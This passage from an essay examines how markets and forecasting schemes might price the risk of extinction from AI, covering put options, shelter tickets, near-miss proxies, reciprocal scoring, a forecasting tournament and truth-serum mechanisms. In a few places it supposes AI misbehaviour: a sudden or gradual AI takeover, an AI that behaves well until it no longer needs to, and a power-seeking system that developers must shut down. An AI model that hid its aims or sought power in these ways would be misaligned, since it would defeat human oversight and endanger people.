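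He also points out that a person who buys puts with her savings and then dies suddenly has not lowered her standard of living. That is true if she would otherwise have left the money in the bank. But if the world survives without a crash, she will have spent up to $10,000 a year on puts that expired worthless, and her pension will be smaller.

### Whether there would be time to spend the winnings

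For the puts to be useful, there must be a period in which share prices have already fallen, the sellers can still pay, and money is still worth having. Let w be the chance that a catastrophe includes such a period, and v the worth of a dollar in that period compared with a dollar today. Suppose the buyer sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe before her put expires, and the put would pay 20 times its cost. Each dollar she spends then brings back, on average,

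0.1 × 20 × w × v = 2wv.

She breaks even or better only if wv is at least one half. If she is 70% sure of a usable period (w = 0.7) and money keeps its full value (v = 1), she can expect to get back $1.40 for each dollar. If money would be worth half as much to her by then, she can expect the equivalent of 70 cents. Her payment ratio for this bet is wv, so Cowen has replaced a bet whose ratio is zero with one whose ratio might be quite high.

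The calculation favors Cowen's argument because it assumes the whole 10% risk falls within the life of one put. If the risk is spread over ten years and she buys a new one-year put every January, each put has about a 1% chance of coinciding with the catastrophe. A put that pays 20 times its cost then returns, on average, at most 20 cents on the dollar when v is 1. To break even with wv at one half, it would have to pay 200 times its cost.

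The puts would recover some of the money in ordinary crashes. If those payouts return 80 cents on each dollar on average, payouts in catastrophes need to cover only the other 20. A dollar may also be worth more to her in a crisis, when she may have lost her job or want to leave the city, so v can be above 1. Puts therefore make more sense as insurance than as a bet on doom, and someone who doubts that AI could ever cause extinction might reasonably buy a few.

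Whether w is high depends on how the catastrophe would unfold:

| Course of events | Share prices beforehand | What the put is worth |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over suddenly | Normal or high | Nothing |
| AI systems gain control gradually during an economic boom | Rising | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks and other AI disasters get worse over several years | Probably falling | A lot, with time to spend it |
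| A frightening incident leads governments to restrict AI, which prevents the catastrophe | AI shares fall | A lot, with a normal life ahead |

In the last row, the put pays because the catastrophe didn't happen. The November sell-off over tighter regulation was a mild version of this. Such a payout benefits the buyer, but a put price that rises on news of tighter regulation is hard to interpret as a probability of extinction.

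One critic on Twitter told Cowen that AIs would control all infrastructure by the time any humans started worrying about a takeover. Cowen replied that the critic was already worried, and that if the problems multiply in public, other people and the markets will notice too. He thinks it is absurd for people to be very confident that they see a danger coming but expect nobody else to see it before the end.

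This is a strong reply to anyone who expects years of increasingly serious incidents. It is weaker against someone who worries for theoretical reasons, for example because a capable AI would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. That person has reason to expect little public evidence, and share prices fall only when people with a lot of money are convinced. In early 2020, a few investors who took Covid seriously before the market did made large profits on puts within weeks. But anyone could follow the case counts, and no one doubted that the stock exchange would survive the pandemic.

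Robin Hanson put a similar challenge to pessimists years before Cowen's posts, in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* on Overcoming Bias. He relied on the economists Pindyck and Wang, who inferred the risk of sudden losses of capital from share returns and other US economic data for 1947 to 2008. They found a 57% chance that a shock would destroy at least 15% of capital within fifty years. Hanson extended their formula and got a 1.6 in 100,000 chance that a single shock would destroy more than half within two centuries. He accepted that markets would not price extinction itself, but asked how likely extinction could be if prices implied almost no chance of lesser disasters. He argued that anyone who disagreed should expect to profit from options that pay in huge disasters, and asked why they weren't buying them.

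But his figure depends heavily on how quickly shocks become rarer as they get larger. When Hanson used a different estimate of that rate, based on past economic contractions, the chance of losing more than half rose from 1.6 in 100,000 to 85%. He also noted that very large disasters may follow a different pattern from small ones. Still, if sellers price puts as though huge crashes almost never happen, some of those puts could pay far more than 20 times their cost, and Cowen's advice could work even if a usable warning period is fairly unlikely.

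### Insurance from a seller who would fail too

Before the financial crisis of 2008, bankers were already buying insurance that would pay only if about a third of Europe's leading investment-grade companies, or half of North America's, defaulted on their debts. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this insurance that year in *End-of-the-World Trade*. A banker he interviewed could think of only two things that might cause so many defaults in North America, an asteroid strike and "a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington".

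Buyers had no reason to think the seller would survive such an event. Some bought from specialist bond insurers that would almost certainly have been insolvent well before any payment fell due. They bought anyway because traders had to show they had hedged against swings in the credit market before they could record the profits their bonuses depended on. If the payout had been their only reason to buy, their payment ratio and the price would both have been close to zero.

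In normal times, $10 million of this insurance cost between $2,000 and $3,000 a year. By early November 2007 it cost between $20,000 and $30,000, and the banker said it was hard to buy in quantity from anyone trustworthy. An observer who divided the price by the sum insured would have concluded that the yearly chance of collapse had risen from about 0.025% to 0.25%.

MacKenzie explains much of the increase differently. Some investors had sold the insurance in deals that magnified their gains and losses about tenfold and could force them to buy it back when prices moved against them. At times the price made sense only if one leading company's default would bring down almost all the others, which was utterly implausible. Selling the insurance at that price was almost certainly an excellent long-term bet, but few traders would do it because they would have to report a loss and hand over collateral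 to the buyer if the price rose further before it fell.

This precedent supports Cowen on how a buyer can get paid. Someone who had bought several years of cover at $2,500 a year could have sold it at a large profit by November 2007, while capitalism and most of the insurers were still intact. Sellers typically had to provide more collateral as the price rose, so the buyer had some protection even if the seller later failed. Exchange-traded puts are safer still, because a clearing house takes collateral from the sellers and guarantees payment. But the clearing house needs working banks, courts and computers, so someone who buys puts against an AI takeover should plan to sell them when other people fear a takeover but it has not yet happened.

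## Betting on events that people will live to collect on

Put options pay in money. Robin Hanson's 2008 post *Refuge Markets* instead proposes selling tickets to a shelter, which people would want far more during a disaster than before it and could trade for years before using. Other proposals would still pay in money but have traders bet on accidents, early signs of danger or new laws instead of the disaster itself.

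### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson imagined a refuge hidden in a mine, with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers would live there with ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and the doors would open every six months for supplies and new residents. The tickets would be for the amateurs' places. Hanson accepted that ticket sales wouldn't cover the costs, so somebody would have to pay for the information and for humanity's better chance of survival.

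His more detailed version, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, puts the refuge under a cheap hotel near an airport. Ticket holders report to the hotel, staff take them down, and experts decide when to seal the doors. He estimates that $2 million would shelter 36 people for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year.

The price of a refuge ticket depends on interest rates, people's wealth and the local economy as well as the danger. Hanson would therefore also sell tickets for the same dates to the equally spartan hotel, which he calls a resort. An economic boom near the airport should raise both prices, so he would measure the danger by how many resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket. He wasn't sure how to correct for the local supply of places. If a second refuge opened nearby, refuge tickets would get cheaper even though the world was no safer.

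Suppose a stay in either place is worth $1,000 in ordinary times, and the chance of a disaster during the stay is 0.1%. If a disaster happens, a place in the refuge would be worth $1 million to the ticket holder, and she has a 25% chance of getting in. The possible disaster adds 0.001 × 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $250 to the value of her refuge ticket, so it trades for 1.25 resort tickets. If that ratio later rises to 1.5 and nothing else has changed, the chance of disaster has doubled.

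An observer who sees only the 1.25 can't work back to 0.1% without knowing what a place is worth and how likely the holder is to get in. But Hanson mainly wanted to compare policies, and these unknowns cancel out in the comparison. He would sell some tickets that are valid only if governments start, say, a geo-engineering programme, and others that are valid only if they don't. If the ratio is 1.25 with the programme and 1.5 without it, traders think the programme would halve the risk.

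The obvious worry is that nobody would honour the tickets. A commenter on *Refuge Markets* predicted that if the US and Russia were about to break off relations, people in power would confiscate them all. Hanson answers that prices are useful as long as ticket holders have a substantial chance of admission. If the 25% in the example fell to 5%, the two ratios would be 1.05 and 1.10, and the programme would still appear to halve the risk. The comparison misleads only if the chance of admission depends on the policy, and Hanson asks which policies could have that effect. This answer is good for geo-engineering but weaker for a law that lets the government seize private shelters in an emergency. If traders thought such a law would halve their chance of getting in, the law would appear to halve the risk of disaster even if it did not.

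### Disasters that no shelter survives

If a refuge gives no protection, a refuge ticket is worth the same as a resort ticket and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if there is no danger.

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) helps to identify the disasters for which this would happen. It separates disasters by how much people differ in their ability to resist them. Some people might live through a terrible war or plague because they are far away, healthy or well supplied, and a refuge could add to their number. If people hardly differ, the disaster leaves either a large population or nobody, and Hanson concludes that only prevention is useful. A refuge would presumably not protect people from an AI that was trying to kill everyone, since it could dig eighty people out of a mine.

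Comparing policies can then give the wrong answer. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of a survivable pandemic from 0.2% to 0.1% but add a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that no refuge could survive. The ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.25, so the programme would appear to halve the risk while actually tripling it. Hanson suggested building refuges of several strengths and using the differences between their prices to estimate how severe a disaster traders expected. That would help with any disaster that the strongest refuge could withstand.

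Sudden disasters are a problem too. Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that a ticket is useful only if its holder has time to reach the shelter. Hanson would deal with ordinary no-shows by selling several tickets of different priority for each place, but that doesn't help if nobody can get there.

### Betting on near misses

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks refuge tickets have a deeper flaw. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he accepts that some markets might outlast a disaster, but says they would do little to correct people who underestimate the risk. People who overestimate it gradually lose money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes, and perhaps not even then. If the true risk is 1% a year, a trader who treats it as zero has a 61% chance of going fifty years without a loss.

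Armstrong would rather have people bet on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident in a biology laboratory. These events recur and people survive them, so traders find out whether they overestimated or underestimated the risk. Suppose one kind of accident has a 20% chance of happening each year, and a trader sells a $1 share in it for five cents every January. After ten years he will have collected 50 cents and, with 89% probability, paid out at least a dollar.

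Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the rate of near misses still requires knowing how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. For meteors, that ratio comes mostly from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle reaching out to its orbit has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc, and a few thousand meteors should pass inside that orbit for each one that hits us. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many nuclear crises to expect for each nuclear war, let alone for AI.

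The Manifold trader Scrooge McDuck hopes to estimate the danger from AI by fitting a curve to smaller disasters and extending it. Plagues, wars and financial crises often roughly follow a power law, so the chance of a disaster exceeding a severity s is proportional to s^(−α), where a higher α means that disasters become rarer more quickly as they get larger. Hanson cites estimates of α of 0.41 for deaths in wars and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. Wars at least a thousand times as deadly are therefore only about 17 times rarer, while terrorist attacks at least a thousand times as deadly are about 16,000 times rarer. Markets on small AI disasters could in principle show whether AI disasters follow a pattern closer to that of wars or terrorist attacks.

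The curve is hard to extend to its far end, because no disaster can kill more people than there are. Hanson extended the curve for wars in two ways. The yearly chance of an event that kills everyone is about one in a thousand if people hardly differ in their resistance, and less than one in three million if they differ a lot. No recorded war has come near to killing most of humanity, so neither the record nor any number of bets on small wars can show which estimate is right.

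Surviving a long run of near misses might be evidence about how dangerous each one was. If each of ten AI accidents had a 20% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving them all, so survival seems to be evidence against the 20% estimate. Some philosophers object that people looking back will always find a record of survival, because otherwise nobody would be looking. They call the histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow, and say that it biases estimates of catastrophic risk. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it does not. Even if Thomas is right, ten survivals would barely help distinguish a 2% risk per accident from a 0.1% risk, since humanity would probably survive all ten in either case.

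### Choosing a proxy question

Proxy questions can also be about events other than accidents, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find the best ones for the risk from AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, which the study counts as extinction. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

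Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each question would remove, on average. A question scores badly if its event would be alarming but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but wouldn't change anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

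Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which were almost useless for this purpose. One popular question, about whether an AI will pass a particular version of the Turing test, would remove 0.27% of the uncertainty. The best new question for 2030, about whether AI systems will be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, would remove 3.6%, mainly because one superforecaster would become a hundred times more worried. The best question for any date, about whether AI will kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response from the world, would remove only 6.3%.

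The researchers also surveyed eleven experts who were worried about AI. Questions about 2050 to 2070 would remove 5.9% of these experts' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030. Their favourite question was whether the world will still lack an AI system in 2070 that is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned with human intentions. But an expert who fears extinction before 2070 still has the problem that there may be nobody left to resolve the question. Proxies that resolve early enough to avoid this tend to be less informative.

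### The part that no market tests

Suppose traders give a proxy event a 30% chance. Forecasters think extinction has a 20% chance if the event happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The total is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 6.7%.

If the 20% should have been 2%, the total is only 1.3%. The market price would be 30 cents in both cases, and the proxy would resolve the same way. Traders are paid for getting the 30% right, but not for choosing correctly between 20% and 2%.

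Most of the disagreement between the study's superforecasters and experts is about how likely extinction would be if a proxy event happened. One such event is developers having to disable or destroy an expensive AI system by 2050 because it has been seeking power. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance on average and the experts gave it 54%. If it happened, the groups' average answers imply a chance of extinction of about 0.6% for the superforecasters and 24% for the experts. The experts' figure is therefore 1.4 times the superforecasters' for the shutdown, but 40 times theirs for extinction following it. (Only five experts answered this question, so the figures are rough.) A market could show which group was better at predicting the shutdown, but it would not settle their larger disagreement about extinction.

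The two groups would also choose different proxies. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put most weight on questions about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or demonstrations of harmful AI. A proxy that one group finds decisive may therefore not persuade the other. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a person might use someone else's breakdown of the problem and fill in their own probabilities. That would show where two people disagree, even if no bet could settle the disagreement.

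Two websites have asked people to forecast the missing numbers directly. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) takes four of the study's indicators and asks for the chance of extinction if each one does or doesn't happen. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* does the same. One copy of its page shows a 34% chance of extinction if AI systems have taken basic freedoms away from large numbers of people by 2030, and 8% if they have not. But once the indicator has happened, these are ordinary extinction questions, and nobody will be alive to collect if the answer is Yes.

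Hardly anyone has traded on Manifold's version, and its prices are barely consistent. They imply a 45% chance of extinction if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't, so the overall chance must be at least 13%. The prices also imply a 13% chance if deep learning revenue keeps doubling every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance can be at most 13%. Both pairs of prices can be right only if the shutdown is impossible and the revenue growth is certain.

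### Betting on what later bettors will think

Fox suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. A commenter on his post describes a version in which somebody asks twenty respected younger people in 2040 which kind of advanced AI they expect to arrive first. Asking them about extinction instead would let a trader collect in 2040 without waiting to see whether it happens. Settling the bet on their answers would also be better than settling it on a 2040 market price, since traders will have as little reason to buy in an extinction market then as they have now.

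However, the panel can only answer if it still exists, so traders would ignore the risk of extinction before 2040. If that risk is 10%, and the panel will put the risk after 2040 at 5%, the total is about 14.5%, but the bet would show only 5%. An earlier date would leave out less of the risk, but the panel would know less.

### Betting on protective laws

Pessimists can also bet on events that would make them safer. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless governments restrict it could buy shares that pay out if governments act, for example if the US stops construction of new AI data centres. She would win if the restrictions happen, which is when she expects to have more time to spend the money, and lose her stake if they don't. Unlike a prepaid bet, this needs no trust between the two sides, and she can trade with people who have no opinion about extinction.

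Suppose a bettor thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and that a dollar will be worth half as much to her if it doesn't pass. Her payment ratio is then 2, which doubles her odds from 0.25 to 0.5, so she will pay up to 33 cents for a share that pays $1 if the moratorium passes.

If she says publicly that the chance is 20% and then pays 30 cents, she shows that she takes the danger seriously. But the market was supposed to forecast the law. If most of the money belongs to people like her, the price will be 33 cents, and a reader can't tell whether the traders are frightened or think the law has a 33% chance. If most of it belongs to people who don't share her fears and think the chance is 20%, they will sell to her until the price is back near 20 cents. The price is then a sound forecast, but it doesn't reflect her fear.

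How much extra she should pay depends on what causes the lost value. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* considers only the possibility that everyone dies before the bet settles. In that case, her break-even price is the chance of the law passing given that humanity survives until settlement. If the contract lasts a year, and she sees a 3% chance of extinction in that time without a moratorium and none with one, the price rises only from 20 cents to 20.5 cents.

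Her price reaches 33 cents only if she also counts the years after settlement. Suppose she lives off fixed savings and expects forty more years with a moratorium but only twenty without one. Without the moratorium she can spend twice as much each year, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to her, under the usual assumption that its value is inversely proportional to spending. Somebody who lives from one pay cheque to the next would spend the same each year in both cases and so has much less reason to overpay.

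It also isn't obvious that pessimists should want to be paid if the law passes. Suppose a pessimist plans to spend her winnings on making AI safe. If governments pass excellent laws, the work may no longer be urgent, and if they are nowhere near passing any, it may be hopeless. Her money would do the most good between these extremes, where a decent law passes or narrowly fails. If she believes the moratorium has a 20% chance and thinks a dollar would be twice as useful without it, she should pay no more than 11 cents. With the same belief, she might pay up to 33 cents if her plans for the money made a dollar twice as useful with the moratorium.

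Someone who would spend the winnings on herself has a simpler case for betting on the moratorium, but even she might find money less useful if the moratorium worked. A pause could give researchers time to build a superintelligent AI that serves everyone, which might make most things so plentiful that an extra dollar would hardly matter.

Passing an AI safety bill may also be a sign of danger. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* points out that politicians might pass one because they are generally cautious, or because AI has already become frightening. If fear is the usual reason, worlds with a bill are more dangerous than those without one, and the survival effect favours betting against the bill passing.

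An actual contract may have little to do with survival. Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* lists a Polymarket contract that pays if a moratorium becomes law anywhere in the United States by the end of 2026. It had attracted about $38,000 in bets from 260 traders. A moratorium in a single state would trigger the payout, and developers could still build elsewhere, so a pessimist has almost no reason to pay more for this contract than anyone else.

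### Bets that reward causing the event

A bet on whether a law will pass gives one side a reason to campaign for it and the other a reason to lobby against it. Most people would accept those incentives, but a market on laboratory accidents would give somebody a reason to cause one. Exchanges already have to police milder cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi fined a congressional candidate in North Carolina and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race.

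Fox's readers disagreed about how serious this danger is. One was willing to bet that large rewards for catastrophe would soon lead somebody to do something horrible. Another replied that a terrorist could already bet against oil companies and then blow up a pipeline, but the predicted wave of such attacks had not come. Betting on a meteor avoids the problem because nobody can send one towards the Earth, but people could arrange the near misses that would teach us most about AI.

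## Scoring forecasters against one another

The panel of younger people in 2040 could settle a bet about extinction before anyone knows whether it will happen. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose using people available now instead. They put the same question to two groups of skilled forecasters and pay each forecaster for predicting the other group's answer.

The payment arrives within weeks, so someone who expects humanity to die out in 2060 has decades to spend it. She gets the same amount whether or not she is right, which makes her payment ratio 1 and removes the incentive to report zero. But the organiser is now paying her to match other people. Her answer reflects what she believes about extinction only if she expects those people to be trying to forecast accurately.

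### Why matching others can reward accuracy

The procedure has four steps:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other.
2. Members of each team share research, argue, and each enter a forecast.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
4. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median.

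A forecaster's penalty is the quadratic score with the other team's median in place of the outcome. If that median is 4%, a forecaster who entered 5% receives a penalty of (0.05 − 0.04)².

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They would say zero with no work, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each of these numbers is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. But if Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, 500 million is the only equilibrium left, because any other number loses them the prize.

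The argument also assumes that hard-working forecasters expect one another to reach the same number. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

A more formal version of the model includes the effort that research takes. Each forecaster's research gives her an unbiased estimate, and more effort makes it more precise. She cares somewhat about being right for its own sake, and she also wants the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks the true value is and what she expects the others to forecast on average. In the model, both equal the estimate from her research, so she reports that estimate. A bigger prize makes her do more research.

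### Two studies

Researchers can check whether this works in practice only on questions that resolve. In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,479 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, to forecast ten quantities for 30 June. These included Covid cases in New York City, vaccinations in India, the oil price, the S&P 500 share index, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Participants gave five numbers for each question. They thought the answer had a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. The researchers excluded 195 people who failed comprehension or attention checks, rushed, or gave logically impossible answers.

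Researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In another, the same prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, prizes would go to five people chosen at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for accuracy prizes.

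The errors below are squared errors, rescaled so that the control group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Lower is better.

| Group | People | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, all five forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
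| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

People scored against the panel did as well on their middle forecasts as people scored on outcomes, but slightly worse across all five forecasts (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the control group overall, but on most of the ten individual questions, the difference between the panel-scored group and the control group could have been due to chance.

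This is good evidence that people will work for a prize that depends on other forecasters. But the test was easier than the intended use, as Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check. The superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes, so participants were trying to match a panel that had its own incentive to be accurate. On an extinction question, each team would be predicting only the other team's forecasts.

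The second study, in the summer of 2020, did use two teams that predicted each other's forecasts. Each team had about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. Over two weeks they estimated US Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, and then how many people would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The study had no control group, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies that the government did not adopt.

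The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (identical rankings would give 1). They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020. Later research supports their view that banning large gatherings achieved little, but gives weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which they ranked as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something different, by about 15% on average.

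The two basic questions about total deaths did get answers. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but there were almost 317,000 deaths in the first nine months alone. A forecaster who predicted the second wave of deaths would presumably have earned less than colleagues who said 110,000, because the prize depended on the other team's median.

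### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argued for using reciprocal scores on questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. According to Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, participants gave their own forecast for every question about a date after 2030 and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those who predicted the two groups' forecasts best got the highest reciprocal scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

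This differs from the 2021 procedure, in which a single number served as both a forecaster's own forecast and her prediction of what others would say. A superforecaster who believes the probability is 10% can now say so and still score well by predicting that her colleagues will say 2%. But the reciprocal score depends only on the prediction, so it gives her no direct reason to think hard about her own forecast.

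The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9% and of extinction at 1%. The median expert said 20% and 6%. For AI alone, Hadshar gives these medians:

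| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

### A gap that discussion did not close

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

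Rewarding agreement doesn't help to choose between 2.13% and 12%. If the organisers scored superforecasters only against superforecasters and experts only against experts, forecasters would score best by reporting their own group's number. If they scored everyone against a group chosen by coin flip, the best report would be the average, about 7%, which might be nobody's opinion. Scoring everyone against a single pooled median would favour the larger group, the superforecasters, since 88 of them and 30 AI experts answered this question in the tournament. Past accuracy doesn't help either, because the two groups did about equally well overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

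The Institute is also testing whether people who predict others' forecasts well make more reliable long-range forecasts. If they do, the risk of extinction is lower than most participants thought. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the top fifth put it at 1.1% and the bottom fifth at 32%. One reading is that the top scorers understood their opponents' arguments best and still found them unconvincing.

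Superforecasters outscored experts at predicting other superforecasters, but the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. This may be because, as Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and in forecasts of extinction this lowers pessimists' scores more. If the median forecast is 1%, someone who believes 0.01% and assumes everyone agrees is wrong by about one percentage point, while someone who believes 30% and assumes the same is wrong by 29. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people strongly worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts. If the score measures error in percentage points, this would rank worried people near the bottom whether or not they are right about AI.

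### Lazy answers and shared mistakes

Anna's hard work rules out lazy answers only if Bob and Charlie know that somebody like her is taking part. On an extinction question, a forecaster could save weeks of work by entering a number that everybody has seen, such as the 1% on Metaculus. If the forecaster expects everyone else to enter that number, it is also the best answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputations, having outside judges rate the written arguments, and keeping team membership secret so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on a number.

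Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had people play a simple game repeatedly and paid them according to how their report compared with another player's. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than honest ones. People who received a fixed fee were more honest, but the game was unusually easy to exploit, and the fixed fee had an advantage because honesty took no effort. Lehmann also describes a more encouraging study by Atanasov and colleagues, who asked about low-probability events. Scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved their accuracy about as much as scoring them on outcomes.

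Better behaviour would not remove shared mistakes, because if both teams make the same one, their medians still agree. A discussion under the Institute's announcement mentions a survey of the public in which asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. One of the Institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect. But if the percentage format did inflate everyone's forecasts, participants could still have predicted one another perfectly.

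### Private knowledge that does not pay

In an early computer game, two players won if they typed the same label for a picture. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

Forecasters have the same reason to leave out what only they know. Suppose everyone puts the risk of a disaster at 10%, and each forecaster then privately sees one piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time. Alarming evidence raises a forecaster's belief to 31%, and reassuring evidence lowers it to 3%. A forecaster at 31% thinks there is only a 38% chance that a colleague on the other team has also seen alarming evidence, so on average she expects the colleague to report 13.5%. If the organiser scores her against that colleague, 13.5% is her best report. But the colleague will reason in the same way, so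 she should adjust her report again. If they all keep adjusting this way, they end up reporting 10%, whatever they have seen.

The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this result because its forecasters have no common starting point to default to. Forecasters asked about extinction have several, including the published results of the 2022 tournament.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But one person in fifty won't move the median unless she convinces her teammates. The calculation also doesn't cover evidence that hardly anybody can find. An employee of an AI company who has seen alarming behaviour in an unreleased model may know something very important about the risk, and she has the most reason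 to keep it out of her forecast.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward private knowledge in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? The organiser scores the predictions for accuracy. The person's own answer earns

ln(share of people who gave this answer / average predicted share),

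where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore makes money when it is more common than the group predicted.

This changes the incentives of the forecasters in the example. One who saw alarming evidence thinks 38% of the others did too, while one who saw reassuring evidence thinks only 22% of the others saw alarming evidence. The group's average prediction will lie between those numbers, so the alarmed forecaster expects "alarmed" to be more common than predicted. The reassured forecaster expects 78% of the others to be reassured and knows that alarmed forecasters will predict only 62%, so she also expects her own answer to be more common than predicted. Each does best by telling the truth if she expects the others to do so.

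The serum needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, so a forecaster would have to choose a range such as "above 5%" instead of naming an exact probability. It also assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs and would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that rational people who start with the same beliefs and keep exchanging opinions must end up agreeing. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament did not end up agreeing, which is evidence against the serum's assumption.

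Without the shared starting point, the serum can reward the wrong answer. Suppose 30% of a group say that the risk of extinction is above 5%. If the group's average prediction of that share was 20%, a "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and a "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Now suppose nobody's view of the risk changes, but worried people overestimate how many others agree with them, as they did in the tournament, and this raises the average prediction to 35%. A "yes" then earns −0.15 and a "no" earns 0.07.

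Lehmann finds that most experiments on the serum test only whether people answer more honestly when told that honesty will maximise their reward, usually without an explanation of why. This message works fairly well. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, for example, it made people less likely to claim that they recognised names the researchers had invented. But the message is true only if everyone else is honest and the serum's assumptions hold, and experienced forecasters might well work that out. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend the serum or any similar mechanism for practical use.

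### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen keep the idea of predicting another forecaster but choose one who knows more. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, such as 2%, which would give it about 50 forecasters on average. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns

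f·ln(new/old) + (1 − f)·ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)),

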